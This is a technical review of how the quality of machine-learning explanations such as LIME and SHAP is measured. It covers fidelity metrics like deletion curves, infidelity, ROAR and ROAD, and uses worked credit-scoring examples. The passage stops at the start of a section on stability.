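# Measuring the Quality of Machine-Learning Explanations: Fidelity, Stability and the Case for Standard Benchmarks

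## What an explanation is and what can be measured about it

An explanation of a machine-learning model is an account of why the model gave a particular output, or of how it computes its outputs in general. People want explanations because the most accurate models are often too large for anyone to follow step by step. A developer may use an explanation to find out why a model made a mistake, and a clinician may use one to decide whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. Researchers in explainable AI have developed many explanation methods, which are procedures that take a trained model and return an explanation. These explanations can be wrong, and there is usually no known correct explanation to compare them with.

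In an interview for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), a data scientist described a loan applicant whom a lender's model had turned down. One explanation method listed a past bankruptcy as a main factor in favour of the denial, while another, run on the same model and application, listed it as a factor against the denial. The data scientist said the model's prediction deserved trust if the first explanation held but not if the second did, which does not help to decide which explanation describes the model. Of the 25 practitioners interviewed at American technology and finance companies, 21 had met some conflict of this kind. In a follow-up online study by the same researchers, 86% of responses came from people who either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

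*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) describes an applicant from German Credit, a public data set of 1,000 loan applicants with twenty features each. The model put this applicant's risk at 70%, and the lender's limit for approval was 25%. The 70% is the model's score, which determines the decision and is what most explanation methods try to account for. A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. A rationale names a set of features without numbers, usually the few with the highest attributions. The German Credit applicant's letter named the length of the loan as the strongest reason for denial and mentioned a credit history that slightly offset it. When the input is an image, the features are pixels, and software can draw the attribution over them in colour as a heat map, also known as a saliency map.

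### LIME and SHAP

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), one of two explanation methods that appear in almost every study of explanation quality. LIME describes how a model behaves near one input instead of describing the whole model.

LIME first cuts the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels. It then makes many copies of the input with some parts switched off at random, and runs the model on each copy. (A deliberate change of this sort, made to see how the score responds, is a perturbation.) Finally it fits a simple linear model *g* to the scores *f*, counting copies close to the original more heavily than distant ones. The fit makes this sum as small as possible:

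$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

Here *z* runs over the copies and π(*z*) is the weight for closeness. A cap on the number of parts in *g* keeps the result short. The coefficients of *g* are the attribution.

LIME works on any model because it needs only the model's outputs. Ribeiro and his co-authors acknowledged two limits. A list of present and absent patches cannot express why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", and if the model's score bends sharply even close to the input, no straight line will fit it well.

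Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. The features are the players and the score is the gain. One adds the features one at a time, records how much the score moves when each arrives, and averages over every possible order of arrival. Written out, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

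$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

where *F* is the set of all features, *S* is a set of features already present, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only those are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With twenty features there are over a million sets to go through, so in practice software estimates the sum.

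For example, suppose a lender's model uses only two features, whether the applicant has a bankruptcy on file and whether the loan is long, and the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 25%.

| Bankruptcy | Long loan | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10% |
| yes | no | 20% |
| no | yes | 16% |
| yes | yes | 70% |

The denied applicant has both the bankruptcy and the loan. If the bankruptcy is added first, the score goes from 10 to 20 to 70, so the bankruptcy gets 10 points and the loan 50. If the loan is added first, the score goes from 10 to 16 to 70, so the loan gets 6 points and the bankruptcy 54. The averages are 32 points for the bankruptcy and 28 for the loan, which add up to the 60-point difference between the denied applicant and the one with neither mark. All the difficulty comes from the interaction between the two marks. Nair, Feng and colleagues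 (2022) point out in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* that the task is straightforward for a model that only adds up separate effects, because then the order makes no difference.

LIME can return different numbers for the same applicant. If its weights are so narrow that the copy with both features switched off has almost no effect on the fit, the best line passes through the other three rows, and the coefficients are 54 for the bankruptcy and 50 for the loan. That line fits the applicant's neighbourhood exactly but predicts a risk of minus 34% for someone with neither feature. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's fit computes Shapley values under a particular choice of weights, so in this example the two methods disagree only because their weights differ.

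They also proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive type that meet three conditions: the contributions add up to the score, an absent feature contributes nothing, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. The theorem assumes a definition of an absent feature, which somebody has to choose, so it does not prove that SHAP is correct. The choice is usually a reference value that replaces the removed feature. The calculation above used an applicant with no bankruptcy and a short loan. If the lender instead uses an approved applicant with a bankruptcy, a short loan and a score of 20%, the bankruptcy contributes nothing and the length of the loan contributes all 50 points. The main reason for the denial has changed although the model has not. The same choice arises with real credit data in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted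 Credit Models* (2026), which compares each declined applicant with a few dozen others who only just passed. These are drawn either from everyone who only just passed or from those most similar to the applicant, and the explanation answers a different question in each case.

Even opposite signs, as in the bankruptcy case, do not necessarily mean that a method has failed. Suppose a linear model's risk score falls by 2 points for every year since a bankruptcy, and the applicant's bankruptcy was one year ago, compared with an average of six. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value is the weight times the distance from the average, here −2 × (1 − 6), or 10 points towards denial. The simplest gradient methods report the slope of the score at the applicant's position, which is −2 and looks like a factor against denial. Both numbers are correct, because the SHAP value compares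 the applicant with the average, while the slope gives the direction in which the score would move if another year went by. The anecdote doesn't include enough detail to tell whether the data scientist's two explanations differed for a similar reason.

### Five qualities

The question "which explanation is right?" should be split into narrower ones, because an explanation can be good or bad in at least five ways. Researchers have metrics for all of them.

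Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation represents the model's actual behaviour. Researchers often test it by removing the features listed in the explanation and measuring how the model's score changes. Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly or when someone runs the method again. LIME draws its copies of the input at random, so a second run may return different numbers. A method that attributed every denial to the length of the loan would be perfectly stable but useless. Consistency is how closely different explanation methods agree about the same model output, and it is clearly lacking in the bankruptcy case.

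Alignment, also called plausibility, is how far an explanation matches the evidence that people consider right. Usability is whether a person can carry out a given task with the explanation. An attribution spread over a thousand features may have excellent fidelity but be too long for anyone to use, which is why LIME limits the length of its explanations. People who overestimate their understanding of a system may also rely on it too much, so *Explainability in Focus*, the report of an expert seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, distinguishes the understanding people report from the understanding they show when tested (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025).

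An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on another, as an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows. They trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. The explanation therefore had very poor alignment. Its fidelity was probably good, because "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class, so using the word would have helped a classifier separate the two classes. The explanation was also useful, because it exposed a classifier that would fail on other text, a problem that a more sensible-looking list of words would have hidden.

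The data scientist with the two bankruptcy explanations was also judging by alignment. An explanation in which bankruptcy counts towards denial matches what people expect of a sound lender, but this is not evidence that it matches how the model works.

Published papers use these words in conflicting ways, and "consistency" suffers most. For Lundberg and Lee it is the third condition in their proof, about what happens to a feature's number when the model changes. Two large reviews of evaluation methods, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, and Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, use it for something closer to getting the same explanation twice. Their other terms correspond only roughly:

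| Quality | Nauta and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | correctness | fidelity |
| Stability, similar inputs | continuity | continuity |
| Stability, repeated runs | consistency | consistency |
| Consistency between methods | one check, filed under coherence | no separate quality |
| Alignment | coherence | plausibility |
| Usability | partly under context | left to studies with people |

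The word "faithful" can also mislead. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* rates the German Credit letter, written by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, as fully faithful. This rating means that the letter correctly reproduced the values, signs and order of the SHAP attributions and the predicted probability. It does not measure how well those attributions describe the credit model.

### From "you'll know it when you see it" to 41 groups of metrics

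In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) already complained that papers called their models interpretable without defining the word, which covered several distinct ideas. Some authors meant transparency, either that a person can work through the whole model in reasonable time, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure has known properties. Others meant explanations added after the fact, which may be informative without revealing how the model works. Lipton also doubted that simple models are automatically clear. For example, in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

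A year later, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, observed that evaluation largely relied on the notion that "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation that researchers still cite. Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, or students whose later test results show whether a system's homework hints helped. Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and simplified tasks. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation, or work out what change to the input would alter that output. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and computes a proxy for quality, such as how few features the explanation uses.

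The third level is by far the cheapest. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered it suitable for kinds of model that experiments with people have already shown to be interpretable, since without that evidence nobody knows what the stand-in represents. They also allowed it for immature methods and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

Nauta and colleagues searched twelve major computer-science conferences from 2014 to 2020 and found 312 papers that introduced an explanation method. Of these, 58% included some quantitative evaluation, 22% included a study with users, and 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable and that the authors may have picked for that reason. Only 23% of the user studies involved domain experts, which is about one in twenty of all the papers. The share relying only on anecdote was falling by the end of the period,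 while the share with user studies stayed near 20%.

The same review also found that papers with a quantitative evaluation measured coherence (alignment) and output-completeness, roughly how well the explanation covers the model's output, more often than correctness. Much of the shift from anecdote to measurement therefore consisted of measuring agreement with human expectations more carefully. The sample stops in 2020 and covers only papers with words like "explain" or "interpret" in the title, so it is poor evidence about practice today. Still, Stumpf complained at the 2025 seminar that many studies never test their explanations on people.

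The number of metrics has grown. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 1,459 papers from a search that ended in January 2025 and kept the 362 that proposed a new automated metric or a variant of one. They sorted the more than 400 metrics into 41 groups, of which eighteen directly address fidelity, twelve address plausibility and only two address what they call consistency. The median group has five papers behind it, and eight groups have only one. These counts leave out papers that only used an existing metric, so they show which kinds of metrics researchers propose, which may differ from the kinds they rely on.

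### Why the numbers still contain judgement

People still judge explanations by eye despite the 41 groups of metrics, mainly because they lack ground truth, meaning a known correct explanation. Directly marking an explanation right or wrong requires knowing how the model reached its output, which is what the explanation was supposed to supply.

Looking at a heat map is not enough to tell whether the method that produced it is sound. An odd heat map may come from a bad method, or from a sound method applied to a flawed model. A reasonable one may come from a method that has missed a model's flaw. Researchers choosing which heat maps to print will also tend to pick pleasing ones.

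The largest group in the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, with 119 papers, compares explanations with a "ground truth". Some of these papers build artificial data so that the right answer is known in advance. Others use marks made by people, such as the region of an image that an annotator thinks matters. The reviewers warn that scores against human marks tend to reflect plausibility, because a model may not use the evidence a person would. An accurate explanation of the newsgroup classifier, for example, would fail such a test.

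Metrics that avoid human marks contain choices of another kind. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they trace the differences between methods to five choices:

- what it means for a feature to be absent
- which reference to compare with
- along which path to move from the reference to the input
- which perturbations count as nearby
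- what quantity to pass back through the layers of a network

In their view, the question of which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which assumptions one prefers. The two answers for the invented lender support this view. Metrics have the same problem, because a test that removes features must also define removal. If its definition matches the one used in a particular method, the test gives that method an advantage.

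Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a rationale can mean that the output depends on the named features, or that those features are enough to produce it. Suppose the invented lender's rationale names only the bankruptcy. Removing the bankruptcy lowers the risk to 16%, which leads to approval, so the denial did depend on it. Keeping the bankruptcy but shortening the loan gives a risk of 20%, which also leads to approval, so the bankruptcy was not enough to produce the denial. The rationale is therefore accurate only on the first reading, and metrics built on different readings can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

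Once someone has fixed the comparison, the claim and the way of averaging, the score is not arbitrary, because it is a fact about the model and the explanation that anyone can recompute. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation can also justify some of these choices. A denial letter, for instance, exists partly to show applicants where they fell short, and this affects what its reasons should be taken to claim. But when they worked through one bank's procedure in detail, the setting supported some of its choices and left others open. Some judgement therefore seems unavoidable, but people can state and defend it.

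Someone must still judge whether a metric's score is good enough. Dembinsky and colleagues found that few metrics come with a threshold for a good explanation. They advise using several metrics and comparing the scores with those of random explanations. This comparison can show that an explanation carries some information about the model, but the lender or its regulator must decide how much information a refused applicant should receive.

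## Fidelity: removing the features an explanation names

If a model relied on a feature, removing that feature should change the model's score. In most fidelity tests, the tester therefore removes the features an explanation names, runs the model again and compares the two scores. Nobody has to mark the correct answer in advance, and the test works on any model that returns a score. The tester still has to decide what counts as removal, how many features to remove and what change in the score counts as success.

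### Deletion and insertion curves

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, worked out a removal test for heat maps. They divided each image into squares nine pixels wide and used the heat map to rank the squares. They filled the top-ranked square with random colours and recorded the network's score for the class it had originally predicted. Then they filled the second square as well, and so on for 100 steps, by which point about 16% of the image was gone. If the heat map has found the evidence the network uses, the score should drop steeply in the first few steps. The average drop is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

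$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\bigr)$$

Here *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after *k* replacements and *L* is the number of steps. The researchers averaged this over 5,040 images from each of three collections. A high value is good only relative to the value for a random order of removal, because the score of a damaged image tends to fall whichever squares are missing. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which several of the researchers had helped to develop, did best of the three methods they compared. It passes the score back through the network, dividing it so that the shares always add up to the original score.

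*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two metrics, deletion and insertion, along with a new explanation method, also called RISE. Deletion sets pixels to zero in order of importance and measures the area under the curve of the model's scores, so a lower number is better. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the sharp pixels in the same order, so a higher number is better. The RISE method runs the model on thousands of randomly darkened copies of an image and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the score high. With a standard image network, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion, against 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, a heat-map method that uses the network's internal activations. On insertion, RISE scored 0.727, LIME 0.694 and Grad-CAM 0.677.

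Petsiuk and colleagues used blurring to hide pixels in the insertion test but not in the deletion test. They explained that if insertion starts from a blank canvas, the classifier may mistake an oval patch of restored pixels for a balloon. Starting from a blurred image reduces this problem, and it also raised the scores of all the methods. Blurring doesn't work for deletion, because a good classifier can often guess a small blurred region from its surroundings. These reasons are sensible, but RISE itself estimates importance by darkening pixels to zero, so the deletion test removes evidence in much the same way as the method it is supposed to judge.

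Sharp heat maps also do better on deletion and spread-out ones do better on insertion, according to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which starts insertion from a black image. RISE did best on insertion, while the paper's own method did best on deletion. The paper recommends deletion because its first steps test the model close to the original image, whereas insertion starts far from it. That argument is fair, but the recommendation also favours the paper's own method.

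### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

A rationale names features without ranking them, so there is no order in which to delete them one by one. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text data sets, therefore used a pair of metrics that treat the rationale as a block. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the text *x*, and let *R* be the words in the rationale. Then

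$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(R)$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the probability when the tester deletes the rationale. A high value is good because it shows that the prediction depended on those words. Sufficiency is the fall when the tester keeps only the rationale. Despite the name, a low value is good, because it shows that those words were almost enough by themselves. To score a feature attribution, DeYoung and colleagues turned it into rationales of several lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%, and averaged the results.

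A small invented model shows how the two metrics can conflict. Suppose a lender gets reports from two credit bureaus. Let *x*₁ be 1 if the first bureau reports a bankruptcy, *x*₂ be 1 if the second does, and *x*₃ be 1 if the loan is long. The risk score is

$$s=0.1+0.5\,\max(x_1,x_2)+0.3\,x_3$$

so either report of a bankruptcy adds 0.5, and a second report adds nothing. The applicant has all three marks and a score of 0.9. Removing a feature sets it to 0.

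| Rationale | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with only it | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| long loan | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| first report | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| both reports | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| first report and long loan | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| all three | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 | 0 |

If the rationale may name only one feature, the long loan rates higher on comprehensiveness and the first report rates higher on sufficiency. Deleting the first report changes nothing, because the second report still triggers the same 0.5. The first report's comprehensiveness is therefore zero, even though bankruptcy is the largest influence on this applicant's score.

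When an explanation can name two features, the best choice still depends on the metric. Naming both reports is better on comprehensiveness, while naming one report and the loan is better on sufficiency. Naming all three features gives the best possible result on both metrics but doesn't tell the applicant which ones mattered most. Comparisons therefore make sense only between rationales of the same length, which someone has to choose.

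Deletion and insertion curves can give opposite rankings of the same two feature orders for the same model. Deleting the loan first and then the two reports gives scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, which average 0.55. Deleting the first report, then the loan, then the second report gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, which average 0.625, a worse result because lower is better for deletion. For insertion, where higher is better, the order that begins with the report averages 0.625 and the order that begins with the loan averages 0.575.

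When DeYoung and colleagues proposed their two metrics, they wrote that how best to measure fidelity "is an open question". Researchers nevertheless use the metrics to promote new methods. In *CID*, for example, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025) cite better comprehensiveness and sufficiency on two medical data sets as evidence that their attributions are more faithful than existing ones.

### Infidelity

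Deletion curves use only the order of the features, and rationales have no numbers at all. A feature attribution makes a stronger claim, because its numbers can be read as predictions of how far the score will move. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, tested those predictions directly. Their metric is the average squared error:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

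Here φ is the attribution and *I* is a perturbation that the tester draws from a distribution of their choice and subtracts from the input. The product *I*ᵀφ is the predicted change in the model's output, and the other bracket is the actual change. In the lender's model every feature is 1 and removal sets it to 0, so the predicted change is the sum of the removed features' attributions. Lower infidelity is better, and zero is perfect.

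One attribution for the applicant with three marks gives each feature the drop in the score when that feature alone is missing, which is (0, 0, 0.3). The Shapley attribution divides the bankruptcy's 0.5 equally between the two reports, giving (0.25, 0.25, 0.3).

Suppose the tester removes one feature at a time and weights each removal equally. The actual drops are 0, 0 and 0.3. The first attribution matches all three, so its infidelity is 0. The Shapley attribution is wrong by 0.25 for each report, so its infidelity is (0.0625 + 0.0625 + 0) / 3, or about 0.042.

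The tester adds a fourth perturbation, which removes both reports, and weights all four equally. Removing both lowers the score by 0.5. The first attribution predicts no drop, so its squared error is 0.25 and its infidelity rises to 0.25 / 4 = 0.0625. The Shapley attribution predicts this drop exactly, so its infidelity falls to 0.125 / 4, or about 0.031. The extra perturbation reverses the ranking, although the model, the applicant and both attributions have not changed.

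Yeh and colleagues proved general results that explain this reversal. If the perturbations remove one feature at a time, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is the one that records the drop in score from removing each feature alone. Shapley values have the lowest infidelity if the perturbations remove sets of every size, weighted as in SHAP, with enough weight on removing all the features to force the attributions to add up to the full drop. Very small changes to single features favour the gradient (the slope of the score). The choice of perturbations therefore largely determines which method scores best. In their experiment on images of handwritten digits, the perturbations removed square patches. An attribution computed to minimise infidelity for those perturbations scored 0.46, against 1.20 for SHAP and 2.38 for the gradient multiplied by the input. When they switched to SHAP's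 perturbations, SHAP scored best.

Low infidelity can still indicate that an explanation is useful to people, as Yeh and colleagues found in a small experiment. They trained two classifiers on pictures that had a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other, so that one classifier relied on the image and the other on the caption. Sixteen people then tried to tell from an explanation which half a classifier was using. They were right 88% of the time with the attribution that minimised infidelity, and between 47% and 53% of the time with three gradient-based methods, which is about as good as guessing. However, the perturbations in this test removed either the left or the right half of the picture, which matched the distinction people had to make. In most applications nobody knows beforehand where to divide the input.

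Infidelity can also conflict with comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the metrics for rationales. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four features and three attributions for it, each of which scored best on a different one of the three metrics. The model's score never rises when a feature is removed, so the conflict does not depend on that odd behaviour.

### Inputs unlike any the model has seen

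All these metrics test the model on inputs unlike anything in its training data, such as a photograph with a hundred squares of random colour or a review with a fifth of its words missing. If the score falls sharply, researchers cannot tell from the test whether the removed features were important or the model behaves erratically on strange inputs.

Samek and colleagues found a related effect when they tested one network on two collections of scene photographs. Gradient-based heat maps initially did better than a random order on the collection used to train the network, but did worse than random on the other. They suggested that gradients are unreliable in regions where the network has not been properly trained. If this can happen with ordinary photographs from a different source, it is a more serious concern with damaged photographs.

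Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the effect could be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network correctly classified 76.7% of ordinary test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. After they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed to classify the images had survived the removal, but the original network could not use it in that form.

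The ROAR (remove and retrain) test has three steps. The tester first uses the original network to produce a heat map for every training and test image. In both sets, the tester then replaces the highest-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90% of the image, with the average colour. Finally, the tester trains a new network from scratch on the damaged training images and measures its accuracy on the damaged test images. Because the new network has learned to ignore the replacement colour, a fall in accuracy should mean that the missing pixels carried information, so lower accuracy is a better result for the heat map.

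Hooker and colleagues evaluated 18 variants of heat-map methods on three image collections, which required 540 modified data sets and five training runs for each variant and level of removal. These are the ImageNet results with 90% of the pixels missing:

| Ranking of the pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| VarGrad, based on gradients | 10.4% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, based on gradients | 11.1% |
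| Random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.4% |

Surprisingly, the methods in the last three rows, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, identified informative pixels less well than random choice did. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes of the score along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided Backprop is a gradient that discards negative signals on its way back through the network. Both were widely used. An edge detector, which uses no information about the network, did better than all three methods. The two successful methods compute heat maps for 15 noisy copies of the image and combine them, by averaging their squares (SmoothGrad-Squared) or taking their variance (VarGrad). Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the heat maps without squaring them, did no better than random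 choice.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop and DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. Four other methods, including Grad-CAM, found pixels whose removal lowered the retrained network's accuracy.

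The basic methods' failure to beat random rankings came partly from the way the test turned a heat map into an order of removal. Gradients and similar attributions can be negative, and the test ranked pixels from the most positive to the most negative, so a pixel with a large negative value counted as unimportant even if it strongly influenced the score. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values first, so that only their size mattered, all three basic methods did slightly better than random. Squaring improved Guided Backprop's result by about eight percentage points. The basic methods were still far behind VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared.

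### Retraining tests a different model

A more basic objection is that ROAR never measures how the original model responds to the removal. An explanation is supposed to describe one particular network, but ROAR measures the accuracy of newly trained ones. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their framework for fidelity metrics because the framework covers only tests of a fixed model.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledged the difference, but argued that if the retrained accuracy drops, the missing pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. If accuracy doesn't drop, that is weaker evidence that the original network didn't use them. In the lender's case, suppose the two bureaus always agree, the model relies entirely on the first bureau's report, and the explanation correctly names that report. After the tester removes it and retrains, the new model can use the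 second report and lose no accuracy. Hooker and colleagues recognised this problem of redundant features and proposed testing several levels of removal, looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once every copy of the information is gone.

Their demonstration on artificial data has the same difficulty. They generated 16 features as

$$\mathbf{x}=\frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10}+\mathbf{d}\eta+\frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

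where the label depends only on the sign of *z*, and the vector **a** is zero for all but four features. Twelve features thus contain no information about the label, only noise. The researchers then removed the twelve first, as the worst possible ranking would. Without retraining, accuracy quickly fell, which wrongly made the ranking look good. With retraining it stayed level until the four informative features began to disappear. They took this as proof that retraining gives the right answer.

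ROAR's answer is right about the data but arguably wrong about the original model. All 16 features share the noise η, so a linear model can use the twelve "uninformative" ones to estimate it and subtract it from the other four. A least-squares fit does give them weight for this purpose. Removing them breaks the subtraction and makes the original model's predictions worse, so a faithful explanation of that model should mention them. The retrained model learns to cancel the noise with the four remaining features, so its accuracy holds up. ROAR is therefore better suited to finding which features contain information that a model of this type could use than which ones a given model did use.

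### ROAD: filling the gaps

Retraining also creates a problem, because the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give a simple example in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heat map marks the object, so the tester blanks it out. The retrained network can still answer correctly by using the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, so the good heat map gets a bad score.

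They described the problem with mutual information, written *I*(*A*; *B*), which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let *C* be the class, *M* the mask (the pattern of removed pixels) and *x*′ the image after the tester has filled the gaps. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the tester wants to measure. The second term is the information in the shape of the holes. The third offsets the second if the filled image does not reveal where the holes are. With a constant fill colour the holes are easy to see, so the third term is close to zero and the shape of the holes distorts the result.

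The contamination was large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values from the photographs. It classified CIFAR-10 images with almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

They therefore made the removed pixels harder to detect. Their method, ROAD (remove and debias), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving each of the four direct neighbours a weight of 1/6 and each of the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their exact averages.

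Rong and colleagues judged the new fill by checking whether different versions of the test ranked eight heat-map methods in the same order. They measured agreement with rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Versions of the test compared | Constant fill | Neighbour fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
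| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the constant fill, Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad ranked last of four related methods when the most important pixels were removed first, and best when the least important were removed first. With the neighbour fill, it ranked best in both orders. Retraining made little difference to the ranking with the neighbour fill, so ROAD skips it and scores the original network. This answers the objection that retraining tests a different model. Skipping retraining also cut the time to evaluate one explanation method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

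Two versions of a test can agree because they share a bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found such a bias in ROAR. They post-processed heat maps without using the model or the data. By a basic theorem of information theory, such processing cannot add information about the model, yet it often improved the ROAR scores. They traced the improvement to blurriness, since masks that remove smooth patches tend to score better than masks that remove scattered pixels. ROAD shows the same pattern.

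*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* had already shown on CIFAR-10 that smoothing its own heat maps raised them to the level of the two best methods in the test, probably because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Rong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.89 between direct neighbours on CIFAR-10, so a network can recover much of a single missing pixel from the pixels around it. The neighbour fill practically does this for the network. Removing a solid patch destroys more information. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared tend to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods remove scattered pixels. Some of the two methods' large lead may therefore reflect the shape of their heat maps more than greater fidelity to the network. One way to check would be to blur all the heat maps equally before the test, including the random ones.

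### Removal in tables of data

ROAD fills gaps using neighbouring pixels, so its solution does not carry over directly to tabular data such as loan applications. Testers of models for such data often shift a feature's value instead of removing it. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) did this for SHAP and LIME on two public data sets, Californian house prices with eight features and red wines with eleven. They used only models whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 models for houses and 27 for wines.

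Their simplest check was whether shifting the feature with the highest attribution changed the prediction more than shifting the one with the lowest. On house prices, this failed for 6% of inputs with both SHAP and LIME. On wines, it failed for 26% with SHAP and 20% with LIME, which the researchers blamed on correlations among the wines' chemical measurements. They also checked whether the ratio between the top two attributions matched, within a tolerance, the ratio between the changes in the prediction when those two features were shifted. Failure rates ranged from 33% for LIME on houses to 70% for SHAP on wines. An attribution can therefore rank features roughly correctly but give a poor estimate of how much each one affects the prediction.

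Between 26% and 33% of the features that the methods rated as nearly irrelevant still changed the prediction or the explanation noticeably when shifted. Spieker and colleagues warn that the explanations are not necessarily wrong, since a low-ranked feature may still matter, or may matter only in combination with others.

The choice of reference value is another reason for caution. In a linear model, a feature at its average value has a SHAP value of zero, yet shifting it still changes the prediction. This would count as a failure on the check even though the SHAP value is correct. LIME's coefficients are closer to slopes, which suit a test based on shifts, and this may partly explain why LIME matched or beat SHAP on each of these checks.

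## Stability: explaining nearly identical inputs

Fidelity tests change an input and measure the model's score, while stability tests measure how much the explanation changes. An explanation can change because the method draws random samples, someone altered the input slightly, or the developer retrained the model. Changes from random sampling are due to the method alone. But the model may compute its score differently for an altered input or after retraining, and an accurate explanation should then change too. Testers therefore need to know what caused a change before they count it against the method.

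### Running the same method twice

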